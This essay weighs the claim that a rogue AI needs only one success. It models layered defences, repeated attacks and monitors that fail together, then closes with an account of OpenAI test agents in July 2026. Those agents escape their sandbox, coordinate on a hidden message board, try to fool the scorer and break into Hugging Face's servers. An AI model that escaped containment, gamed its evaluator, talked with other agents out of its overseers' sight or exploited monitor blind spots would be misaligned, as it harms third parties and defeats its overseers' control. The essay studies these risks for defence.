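# Attacker and defender asymmetries in contests between AI and human institutions

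## The two claims and how to compare them

In writing about AI risk, the single-success claim is that a hostile AI needs to succeed only once, while the people defending against it must succeed every time and everywhere. The attacker is an AI system, or a group of them, acting against the will of the people responsible for it. The defenders are the developers, firms, governments and publics that try to stop it with whatever tools they have, including other AI systems. The rival claim is that an intruder has to avoid every alarm, while the defenders need to notice it only once and can then switch it off. Both claims are older than AI. Each is true of only some contests, and people who repeat them as slogans often have different kinds of success in mind.

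### Where the claims come from

The best-known wording of the single-success claim is "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always", as the republican newspaper An Phoblacht (2016) printed it. It comes from a statement in which the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), which was fighting to end British rule in Northern Ireland, admitted to bad luck in a bombing. Early on 12 October 1984 the IRA had bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton during the conference of Britain's governing Conservative Party, aiming to kill the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, and her cabinet. The bomb killed five people, but Thatcher was unhurt and opened the conference at 9.30 that morning, according to The National Archives' *The Brighton bomb* (2014).

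The details of the attack partly support this. More than three weeks earlier Patrick Magee, an IRA bomb maker, had hidden the device behind a bath panel on the sixth floor and set a long timer. Before Thatcher arrived, a police dog and its handler searched the first floor, where she was staying, but nobody searched the floors above. The aftermath fits the slogan less well. Detectives identified Magee from a single trace, a partial palm print on the hotel's registration card. In June 1985 police arrested him in Glasgow along with four others, who were planning sixteen more bombs, and disabled the one already in place.

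Computer security specialists call the IRA's idea the "defender's dilemma". O'Reilly's table of contents for *Writing Secure Code* (2002), a manual for programmers, divides it into four principles. The first is that defenders must protect every point, while an attacker can choose the weakest. The second is that defenders can prepare only for attacks they know about, while an attacker can look for new ones. The third is that defenders must be constantly vigilant, while an attacker can choose when to strike. The fourth is that defenders must follow rules that attackers can ignore. This last principle doesn't concern how many times each side must succeed, but it matters a good deal when the defenders are companies and governments that answer to courts.

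Security professionals tend to share the pessimistic view. Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) interviewed 18 chief information security officers for *The Defender's Dilemma* and found that they thought attackers had the upper hand and would keep it. That finding only measures opinion. The study's more useful observation is that hackers weigh effort against gain, so most systems need only be more trouble to break into than they are worth. The exception is a system that a state intelligence service is determined to get into, which has to be close to impenetrable. An AI attacker with a fixed aim and one developer's computers to escape from would probably resemble the intelligence service more than the ordinary hacker.

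In a 2009 TaoSecurity blog post, *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, the security specialist Richard Bejtlich argued that the dilemma reverses once an intruder is inside. He granted that an intruder needs only one weak machine to get in. But an intruder who is in leaves traces, and the defender needs to spot only one of them to start an investigation. Intrusions leave more traces as they spread, so the biggest are the most likely to be discovered. Libicki and colleagues describe many serious attacks as having two stages, in which the attackers first get into an ordinary user's computer and then use it to move through the network towards their target. The defender's dilemma applies to the first stage and Bejtlich's "intruder's dilemma" to the second.

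This claim holds only if someone is looking, and Bejtlich noted that security teams often do not own the machines they would need to watch. It also depends on how long the intruder stays. In a companion post, TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), Bejtlich conceded that a brief intrusion that takes little data is harder to detect, but counted this as good news because the intruder gets little. That reasoning works when the intruder needs to take a large archive or stay a long time, but not when ten minutes inside are enough to do the damage.

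The two claims are compatible, so the practitioners who want to drop the defender's dilemma altogether go too far. *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage* calls the dilemma a misconception because defenders know their own systems and can shape them, for instance by building choke points that any intruder has to pass. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine standard arguments for the attacker's advantage, including "attackers only need one success", and nine for the defender's, including "attackers must penetrate all defenses". Under layered defence, an attack may have to get past a firewall, then antivirus software, then a system that watches for odd behaviour, and a slip at any of these can end it. But the attacker can run the whole campaign again, and only one campaign has to get through. Sometimes one flaw makes the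 layers irrelevant. The Heartbleed bug, for example, let outsiders read other people's private information from web servers that had few further defences.

Lohn also offers a thought experiment with AI on both sides. A strong defending AI finds and fixes a million weaknesses, while a weak attacking AI finds a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. But this assumes that both sides draw more or less at random from an enormous pool of weaknesses. If the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one would find, the attacker has no way in. Lohn does not choose between these two possibilities, although the weaker AI's chances depend heavily on which is right.

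### The claims applied to AI

An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to work through a task in many steps, running commands or sending messages, without a person approving each step. The model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training. The weights are stored as files, so anyone who copies the files has the model. Running a large model takes specialised chips. A data centre is a building that houses many of these chips, with the electricity and cooling they need.

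For AI, the single-success claim is usually that only one copy of one model has to escape from one developer, while developers have to prevent escape in every run of every model. A broader version applies the claim to whole fields of conflict instead of points on a network. If an AI could win by hacking alone, or by an engineered disease alone, strong defences in every other field would not stop it.

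*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a role-playing exercise in Washington in which the players lost to a rogue AI. The players, who included well-known AI thinkers and government figures, saw the AI go openly rogue and shut it down across the world, even unplugging the servers. But the shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers out of reach. This is thin evidence, because the result rested on the players' judgment rather than on an AI actually beating anyone. After the game, they largely agreed that the escaped system would probably find some way to expand. The post also mentions that the players had handicapped themselves by switching off every AI that might have competed with the rogue one.

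The intruder's dilemma also applies to AI. Holden Karnofsky, who thinks AI could win, gives one of the clearest statements of it in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagines a huge population of AI systems that coordinate against humanity. Most of them run in a few places, which people can attack or cut off if the systems' intentions become obvious to everyone. The systems therefore need property of their own, safe from shutdown, before they are discovered. Karnofsky expects that they could get it, for example by recruiting people to rent servers for them, and thinks a fairly modest amount might be enough. The dispute is then about how hard it is to get that property unnoticed.

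Defenders have four kinds of advantage in such a contest. They have physical control, since people own the data centres, the power supply and the chips. They have legal authority, so governments can order a company to act, seize equipment and arrest anyone who helps the attacker. They have legitimacy, so employees, soldiers and the public mostly cooperate with institutions whose right to give instructions they accept, whereas an attacker has to deceive, pay, threaten or win over people. Finally, they can shut an AI system down, by anything from ending a program to cutting the power to a building.

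Most of these advantages have counterparts in Lohn's list for ordinary computer security, where defenders design the environment, can shut off a machine under attack, and face opponents whom the law treats as criminals. Lohn's opposite list explains why defenders may be slow to use their advantages, since their organisations need approvals and their customers need the systems to stay on. The four advantages also depend on one another. Shutting down a data centre requires someone who can reach the switch, someone with the authority to order it, and staff who obey. An attacker that defeats one of the four may also weaken the others, so they should not be counted as independent defences.

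### Breach and lasting control

A burglar who gets into a house through the kitchen window has achieved a breach, which means getting past one or more defences. The owner may still come home, call the police, recover the television and fit a better lock. Lasting control is power that an attacker keeps even after people know about it and try to take it back. The burglar would have lasting control if they were still living in the house a year later, and the owner, neighbours and police all knew but couldn't get them out.

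Breaching a defense and holding on to the gains once people come looking take different skills, so evidence that an AI can do one is weak evidence that it can do the other. Breaches are common, and an AI agent that gets out of a test environment has made one, but its escape does little to show that it could hold on to anything afterward.

An attacker can also do permanent harm without gaining lasting control. If the burglar burns the house down, nobody controls it, but the owner has still lost it. A defence that relies on taking things back later does nothing against such harm.

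### Three questions for any contest

One way to compare the two claims is to ask which side the offense-defense balance favors, meaning how much an attacker must spend to win compared with what the defender must spend to prevent it. The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* traces the concept to a nearly 50-year-old literature that dealt mostly with conventional and nuclear war. An old military rule of thumb is that an invader on land needs about three times the defender's forces, which gives defense the edge. In computer security, people commonly believe that attackers have the edge, though there is no consensus.

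The trouble is that people use the term for several things at once, including money, damage and the temptation to strike first. Lohn doubts that a single balance is worth defining, and mentions cost estimates for offensive cyber operations that differ by a factor of a million. Even a good estimate would leave the single-success claim unsettled. An attack can be ruinously expensive and still need to work only once. Three further questions do more to settle it:

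1. What counts as success for each side?
2. May a side that has failed try again?
3. Can anyone undo the loss?

How much the IRA had to do at Brighton depends on what counts as success. One bomb could have killed the prime minister, but it would hardly have been enough to end British rule, which is what the IRA's statement demanded. Papers in The National Archives show that the bomb slowed the talks between London and Dublin, but those talks still produced an agreement the following year. In the Washington exercise, the AI's success consisted of surviving on a few computers, a much lower bar than ruling anything, and the players used their judgement to fill in the rest. The defenders' goal needs to be defined just as carefully. Libicki and colleagues hold that a security programme should minimise the sum of what an organisation spends on protection and what attacks cost it. A company with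 that aim expects some breaches and plans to survive them, so it doesn't have to stop every attack.

Lohn observes that a failed attempt does an attacker little harm unless it exposes the attacker's methods or equipment. But an attacker that wants to stay inside a network may have to succeed repeatedly, because defenders may keep finding it and removing it. If the attacker must win before some date, defenders may only need to delay it a few times. With AI, it is harder to say what counts as one attacker. A model whose attempt fails may be shut down or retrained and never get a second attempt, but other copies, other companies' models and next year's models remain. The single-success claim relies heavily on treating all of these as one attacker that can keep trying indefinitely. That is fair if any of them could do the same irreparable harm, but misleading if the claim is about what one particular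 system can risk.

The third question matters most. Where defenders can repair the damage, the contest continues after a successful attack. They restore the files from a backup, run the plant by hand or count the paper ballots, and they know more than they did before. The claim that defenders "must succeed every time" is false in such a contest, because they only have to win often enough and recover fast enough.

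When a loss is permanent, the first successful attack ends the contest. The defenders' earlier victories bought time, but there is no later round in which to use what they learned. Those victories usually don't end the contest, since the attacker or a successor can try again. The single-success claim is therefore strongest for assassination, extinction, and lasting control, which is permanent almost by definition. It is weaker if the defenders can also win permanently, for instance by removing the attacker's means of trying. Even for a permanent loss, the claim does not establish how likely disaster is, which depends on the chance of success at each attempt and on whether the defenders lower that chance after each failed one.

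## The mathematics of many attempts, many layers and many steps

An attacker who needs only one success benefits from repeated attempts. If each attack has a 1% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, 100 attacks have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and 500 have a 99% chance. With any fixed chance per attack above zero, the chance of at least one success approaches certainty as attempts continue. Defenders benefit in a similar way from adding layers. An attack that must beat ten independent layers, with a 50% chance at each, gets through all ten about once in a thousand tries. The outcome depends on how quickly each side can add attempts or layers, and on whether the layers fail independently.

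### Layers against attempts

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) analyzes the mathematics of many attempts for AI attackers inventive enough to make every attack different. Most automated attacks today are numerous but identical, so a target that withstands one withstands them all. If AI varies each attack, a target that withstands one could still fall to another.

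In Lohn's model an attack must get past n layers, each of which fails with chance p. The chance that all of them fail is p^n. The chance that N independent attacks all come to nothing is (1 - p^n)^N, so the chance L of at least one success is:

L = 1 - (1 - p^n)^N

Lohn's example has five attacks and ten layers, each of which lets through 43% of the attacks that reach it (p = 0.43). Each layer is a poor defence, but a single attack has only about a 0.02% chance of getting through all ten, and the chance that at least one of the five does so is about 0.1%.

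When L and p^n are both small, the formula reduces to N ≈ L/p^n. Each extra layer then multiplies the number of attacks needed by 1/p, which is about 2.3 in this example. If the attacker goes from five attacks to five million, it is certain to succeed against ten layers. To bring L back down to 0.001, the defenders need 27 layers of the same quality, so 17 more layers make up for a millionfold increase in attacks. Alternatively, they could keep the ten layers and improve each one until it stops 89% of attacks instead of 57%.

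Giving every layer the same p is a cautious choice, because layers with a given average p offer the least combined protection when they are all equally good. Finding 17 more layers is the greater difficulty. Lohn grants that each may slow down work, annoy users or cost money, and the model also requires every new layer to fail independently of the others.

Lohn's second model covers defences that will all fall eventually but are meant to slow the attacker down until someone notices. An attack succeeds with probability e^(-λτn), where λ is the rate at which defenders detect attackers, τ is the time an attacker takes to beat one layer, and n is the number of layers. If AI makes both sides faster by the same factor, λτ doesn't change, though a faster attacker can fit in more attacks. It matters far more if one side gets faster than the other. With ten layers and λτ = 1, an attack has about a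 0.005% chance of success. If only the attacker doubles its speed, the chance rises to 0.7%, roughly 150 times higher.

It is unclear which side AI will speed up more. An attacker that sends fake emails still has to wait for people to open them, and the network limits how fast it can transfer stolen files. Defenders can also slow an attack, for example by requiring a person's approval for risky actions.

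### Attackers that learn

The first model assumes that an attacker gains nothing from its failures. Lohn also considers one that learns, so that once it has broken a layer, the layer stays broken for it. On average it needs (1 - p)/p failed attempts per layer, or n(1 - p)/p in all. Every attempt gives the defenders a chance d of noticing. If they notice, they remove the attacker and repair every layer, and it has to start again. For N_A separate attackers, Lohn puts the chance that at least one gets through unnoticed at:

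L = 1 - (1 - (1 - d)^(n(1 - p)/p))^(N_A)

The worked example has 100,000 attackers and 15 layers. Each layer takes 20 attempts to break on average, and the defenders notice 5% of attempts. An attacker with average luck fails 285 times and has about a one in two million chance of staying hidden throughout. The risk from all 100,000 is just under 5%.

This is too optimistic, because the formula assumes every attacker has average luck. With 100,000 attackers, the result depends on the luckiest ones. In the example, each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking the layer and a 5% chance of giving the attacker away, so which comes first is roughly a coin toss, and an attacker has to win about 15 tosses in a row. An exact calculation gives each attacker about a one in 22,000 chance, so on average four or five of the 100,000 get through, and the risk of at least one success is about 99%. The defenders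 need 22 layers, rather than 15, to get that risk back under 5%. Lohn's general point still holds, since each further layer cuts the risk nearly in half, but the example is not a reliable guide to how many layers are safe.

Lohn also assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. Human criminals have good reason to be that careful, but copies of one AI model with a common aim have less. If the copies pool their findings, the group needs only those 285 failures in total, and each could come from a different copy. The defenders would then catch about 14 copies, and each one caught would reveal very little about which layers the group had already breached.

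The model also leaves out an advantage for defenders. When they catch one attacker and patch the flaw it used, they shut out every other attacker relying on that flaw. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether attackers share information about flaws faster than defenders patch them. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) suggests that attackers are more likely to be faster, since exploiting a weakness usually takes less coordination than defending everything. This is plausible for a society with thousands of separate organisations to protect, but less obvious for a single AI developer that can update all its machines at once.

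### When one cause defeats every layer

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several defences at once. A stolen administrator password, for instance, might open the firewall, switch off the antivirus software and silence the alarms. If there is a chance c that the attacker has something like this, Lohn's first formula becomes:

L = c + (1 - c) × [1 - (1 - p^n)^N]

Adding layers pushes the part in square brackets towards zero but does not change c. With c at 1%, Lohn's ten layers and five attacks give a risk of 1.1%, and a hundred layers would still leave a risk of 1%. The risk grows if the attacker can keep searching for a weakness that defeats every layer. If each attack has an independent 0.1% chance of finding one, a thousand attacks have a 63% chance of finding at least one, however many layers there are.

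*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) argues that combining techniques for keeping AI models safe helps less when the techniques tend to fail together. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten will fail in one case in ten billion. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten will fail in 10% of cases, which is worse than using one technique that fails 1% of the time. Dung and Mai compared seven real techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that many of the failures are shared. For example, safety may cost money or reduce performance, and a developer who won't accept that may weaken several techniques at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends "multiple independent and overlapping layers" but warns that they are unlikely to be enough on their own.

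Nuclear engineers look for common causes by asking what components have in common. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups together parts with a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, because such parts are more likely to fail together. For AI defences, the obvious thing to have in common is the model. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes software projects where one family of models writes the code, reviews it and then attacks it to find flaws. Let b be the chance that the builder puts a flaw into a given task, and t the chance that the checker misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that a flaw escapes is:

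P = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

E stands for the average. Cov, the covariance, is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same tasks. Suppose a fifth of tasks are hard, and on those the builder errs half the time and the checker misses half the errors. Neither fails on the other tasks. Each then has an average failure rate of 10%. If their failures were independent, 1% of tasks would get through with a flaw, but in this example 5% do.

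Using one model to both write and review code raises the covariance further. A model often writes a certain kind of bad code because its training made that code seem normal, and the same training makes it less likely to flag the code in review. Poisoned training data, or an instruction that tricks the model, would also work against every layer that uses that model. Ghanem calls the claim about all three roles a hypothesis because nobody has measured them together, though researchers have measured parts of it.

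In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately, then ran a million tests and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, varying the model, the agent software and the programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the entry test. At least two of these failed the same test in 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the instructions.

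Redundancy still helped. Over the million tests, a single program failed 387 times on average, while three programs voting together failed 131 times, about two-thirds less often. Most of the possible trios never failed. But if the failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found something similar across twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs delivered about 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

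Copies of one model look even less independent at forecasting. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten copies whose errors had a correlation of about 0.68 had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the standard formula, N equally correlated sources are equivalent to N/(1 + (N - 1) × correlation) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.68, this number never exceeds about 1.5, however many copies are added. The value of c limits the benefit of adding layers in the same way.

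Buying models from several companies is a partial remedy at best. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Companies train on much of the same public text, so models from different suppliers may still share blind spots. The problem may also be getting worse for defenders. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reported, according to Ghanem, that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

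Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, cautions that such figures can exaggerate how much models depend on one another, because even unrelated models will both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong. That is a fair objection to calling the models copies of each other, but an attack that is hard for every model to spot still gets past both layers. The cause of these shared failures matters when choosing a fix, since swapping one model for another won't help much if the attacks are hard to recognise.

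Layers that work differently from the model are more likely to catch the faults it misses. Ghanem suggests conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs, which, for the kinds of fault they cover, don't share a model's blind spots. A person can also be an independent check, but is less independent after reading the model's verdict.

People can also fail together from a common cause. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that extra guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less safe. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* lists Sagan's three reasons: a shared error can defeat all the guards, each guard may slack off because the others are there, and the organisation may take more risks because it feels protected. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supported two of the three. An extra AI monitor with access to sensitive systems could also backfire by giving attackers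 one more thing to subvert.

### The attacker's chain of steps

In the intruder's dilemma, an attacker has to complete every step of a plan without being detected. If the plan takes k steps and defenders have an independent chance d of detecting each one, the attacker completes it undetected with probability (1 - d)^k.

| Steps needed | 1% detection per step | 5% detection per step | 20% detection per step |
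|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 77% | 33% |
| 20 | 82% | 36% | 1% |
| 60 | 55% | 5% | about 1 in 650,000 |

Even a modest chance of detection at each step makes a long plan likely to fail. If defenders detect 5% of steps, an attacker that needs 20 steps fails almost two times in three. If they detect 20%, its chance of success drops to about 1%. The table also shows that the attacker's best response is to find a shorter plan. If it can cut 20 steps to five, its chance of success at 20% detection rises from about 1% to 33%.

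Using more attackers can raise or lower the chance that an attack succeeds, depending on what happens when defenders catch one. Suppose ten copies of an AI each need to complete 20 steps, with a 5% chance of detection at each step. If catching one copy has no effect on the others, there is a 99% chance that at least one finishes. But if the copies move in step and the first detection leads the developer to shut down all ten, they must complete 200 steps between them without being detected, and the chance of that is about 1 in 28,500. A developer that can stop every instance of its model therefore has an advantage that the owner of a single hacked network lacks.

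These calculations assume that detection leads to eviction. Often it won't, because nobody reads the alert, or staff mistake it for a fault, or they remove one stolen account while the attacker keeps another. If defenders detect 20% of steps but act effectively on only a quarter of those detections, they have a 5% chance of evicting the attacker at each step, and the attacker's chance of completing 20 steps without being evicted goes from 1% back up to 36%. If they never act, it is 100%. Evicting an attacker from one network also doesn't remove copies already running on other people's hardware.

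Slow eviction has a similar effect. If the defenders take as long to respond as the attacker takes to complete ten steps, an alert during the last ten steps of a twenty-step plan comes too late. Only the first ten steps put the attacker at risk, so with a 20% chance of detection at each step, its chance of success is 11%. Speed could matter most for an AI attacker here, because a faster attacker completes more steps during the same human delay. Letting the person who sees the alert shut down the affected systems may then do more good than spending on better detection.

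Defenders can also overestimate their chance of detection here if failures share a common cause. If the monitoring system cannot detect the attacker's method at all, extra steps won't expose it. With 20 steps and a 20% chance of detection at each, the attacker has a 1% chance of going undetected, but a 10% chance that the monitor has this blind spot raises that to 11%. A monitor built on the same model as the attacker is an obvious candidate for such a blind spot.

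### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied both slogans in another form. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, asked how people's separate efforts combine into a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. Under the weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, while under the best-shot rule it gets as much as its largest contributor does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies this to computer security with the example of a walled city. The city's defence depends on the lowest point of the wall if enemies can attack a single wall anywhere, but on the highest wall if there are several, one inside another.

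Preventing the escape of dangerous AI is close to a weakest-link problem, because the least careful developer with a capable enough model sets the level of safety for everyone. Noticing an attack is closer to a best-shot problem, because one alert observer may be enough. Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under the best-shot rule, and *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this with experiments. People who neglect their own link harm themselves along with everyone else, while people who neglect to keep watch can hope that others are watching. Every defender therefore has a reason to leave the watching to others, which makes it less reassuring that defenders need to notice an intruder only once.

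In a weakest-link system, nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful participant. Varian also shows that when care is more burdensome for some participants than for others, adding participants makes the system less reliable, because the outcome depends on the one who finds care most burdensome. Each additional company with a dangerous model could be that participant.

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) adds an attacker who needs to win only one front, while the defender must hold them all. When there are many fronts, the defender's expected payoff falls to zero, even if it has an advantage on each of them, and it sometimes does best to surrender without a fight. Lohn's result seems opposite because it describes layers that stand one behind another, all of which the attacker must beat, whereas Clark and Konrad's fronts stand side by side. A real network has both,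 with several ways in and a few layers behind each. One more layer makes up for many extra entrances, but only if the defenders pay to install it at every entrance.

In Varian's contest between one attacker and one defender, each side compares the cost of effort with the value of winning. If the defender has the lower cost relative to value, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to keep it away. If the attacker has the lower cost, the defender has to make its maximum effort. An AI that can try again for the price of some computing time may well have the lower cost.

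### When both sides invest more

Lohn's formulas show what happens when one side adds attacks or layers, but AI will probably increase what both sides can do. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask who benefits if both sides increase their effort together. In two of the cases they model, attackers gain at first and defenders gain later.

The hunt for software flaws is one of these cases. If a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them, and the defender independently finds and fixes D, the attacker is left with an average of A × (1 - D/N) usable flaws. If both sides find the same number of flaws, this average rises at first as that number grows, then falls as the defender leaves fewer flaws unfixed. In a program with ten flaws, the average is 0.9 if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 if each finds nine, and zero if both find all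 ten.

The same formula applies to the two AIs in Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, where the defender finds a million flaws and the attacker finds a thousand. If there are two million flaws and both search at random, the defender will miss about 500 of the attacker's thousand. To leave the attacker with less than one flaw on average, the defender has to find more than 99.9% of all the flaws. Even a thousandfold advantage may therefore be too small, unless there are few enough flaws to find them all and the defender fixes flaws faster than new code adds them.

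Although correlation between layers weakens a defence, Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the defender does better if both sides tend to discover the same flaws, because it then fixes the ones the attacker would have used. It is therefore sensible for a developer to check its software with a model like the attacker's, but the similarity becomes a disadvantage if the developer then relies on the same model to catch whatever slips through.

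Garfinkel and Dafoe's other case is a land invasion. When both sides have few troops, an attacker can concentrate on a gap, as Germany did in 1940 when it went around the fortified Maginot Line on France's eastern border. A defender with enough troops can hold the whole front. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would probably have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that are together sufficient, but not necessary, for this pattern. Two of them are that the defender can eventually cover every point of attack and that it wins wherever its coverage is full. In missile defence, full coverage is probably out of reach. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, 9% of the missiles get past. That is about one missile out of ten, or about ninety out of a thousand, even though the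 ship fires a hundred times as many interceptors at the larger number. Investment by both sides helps only the attacker, because the defender cannot reach full coverage with interceptors that sometimes miss and get in each other's way.

Monitoring AI agents may be more like missile defence than fixing software. A piece of software has a limited number of flaws, but the number of times agents could misbehave keeps rising as a company runs more of them. If the company runs ten times as many agents and ten times as many monitors, and the monitors keep missing the same share of bad behaviour, they miss ten times as much. The company has to lower the miss rate as it grows to keep the amount of missed behaviour from rising.

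The two sides may also grow at different rates. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that as costs fall, more people can afford a given level of AI. Training an image classifier to a certain accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In Lohn's terms, this raises N. But the same savings let the biggest developers train better models, so they usually reach a dangerous capability first and have some time to prepare defences before others acquire it. That lead is useful in software, where developers can use a better model to find flaws before attackers exploit them with a weaker one. Pilz and colleagues doubt that it would be enough in biotechnology, where attack may be so much easier than defence that even a superior model couldn't compensate.

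## A real contest: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. Nobody had told them to do it. Hugging Face removed them about two days after they first ran commands on its machines. OpenAI took another week to work out that the intruders were its own agents.

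OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off safeguards it uses for customers. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to keep it away from the internet and from other agents. But the agents could all reach one shared service, Artifactory, from which they installed software packages.

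Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of them had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work in groups, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

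### The message channel and the first clean-up

The trouble began in training, two months before the break-in. OpenAI's technical report dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the service became a message board. The agents could post without hacking because OpenAI had given them a shared login for installing packages. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet through the service, partly by using what others had posted.

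OpenAI's staff saw parts of this early. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, along with some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the package service, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

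On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the service and it went down. The responders who looked into the outage found an unauthorised user account and software that agents had installed to run commands. This time OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board. The leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, although the May team and the June responders had both come across it.

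Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC), agents reached the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board that worked differently. In Lohn's model of attackers that learn, an attacker that defenders catch has to start again from nothing. Here only the package service was reset, and rebuilding it could not remove the research model's habit of improvising communication between agents. The model had trained during the weeks when the old board was running, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded this behavior.

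### The intrusion

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour comes from outside OpenAI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted about 1,200 agents on the new board between 8 and 13 July. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments. Others tried to recruit agents that had little of their budget left, pressing them to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but teach the group something.

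Most of the agents were trying to get a passing score on a task they could not do. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the task, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and Hugging Face seemed a likely place to find clues about how it worked. On 10 July an agent found 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them to the board.

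Early on 11 July an agent extracted some secrets from a Hugging Face machine. After another agent repeated the method and posted it, hundreds dropped their other projects and joined in. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for several hours, over 90% joined quickly. A minority refused. OpenAI quotes agents that called the attack unethical in their written reasoning, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

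At 16:07 on 11 July an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face worker, a machine that processes the datasets users upload. The agents eventually ran code on 41 of these production workers. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one worker to having administrative access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

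Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* (2026) replays 17,613 recorded actions from 9 to 13 July. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that most of them failed. The activity was uneven, with 44% of the actions on 11 July alone, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The damage to customers was small for an intrusion this deep. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test, according to a Hugging Face summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

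Early on 12 July many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators do not know why. The remaining agents continued into Hugging Face's internal network and source code until 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their network access. The last recorded action was at 14:14 that day. The earlier loss of the coordinators probably made it easier for Hugging Face to evict the remaining agents.

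### How Hugging Face got the agents out

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out real threats from its daily security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting the signals that exposed the intrusion. But the consultancy noze, which summarised the company's later timeline, notes that several layers of security had raised signals during the attack and nobody ranked them high enough or connected them in time.

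The day of the week may have mattered too. The attack peaked on a Saturday. The disclosure, published the following Thursday, dates the detection to "earlier this week", so the agents probably worked unopposed for most of the weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

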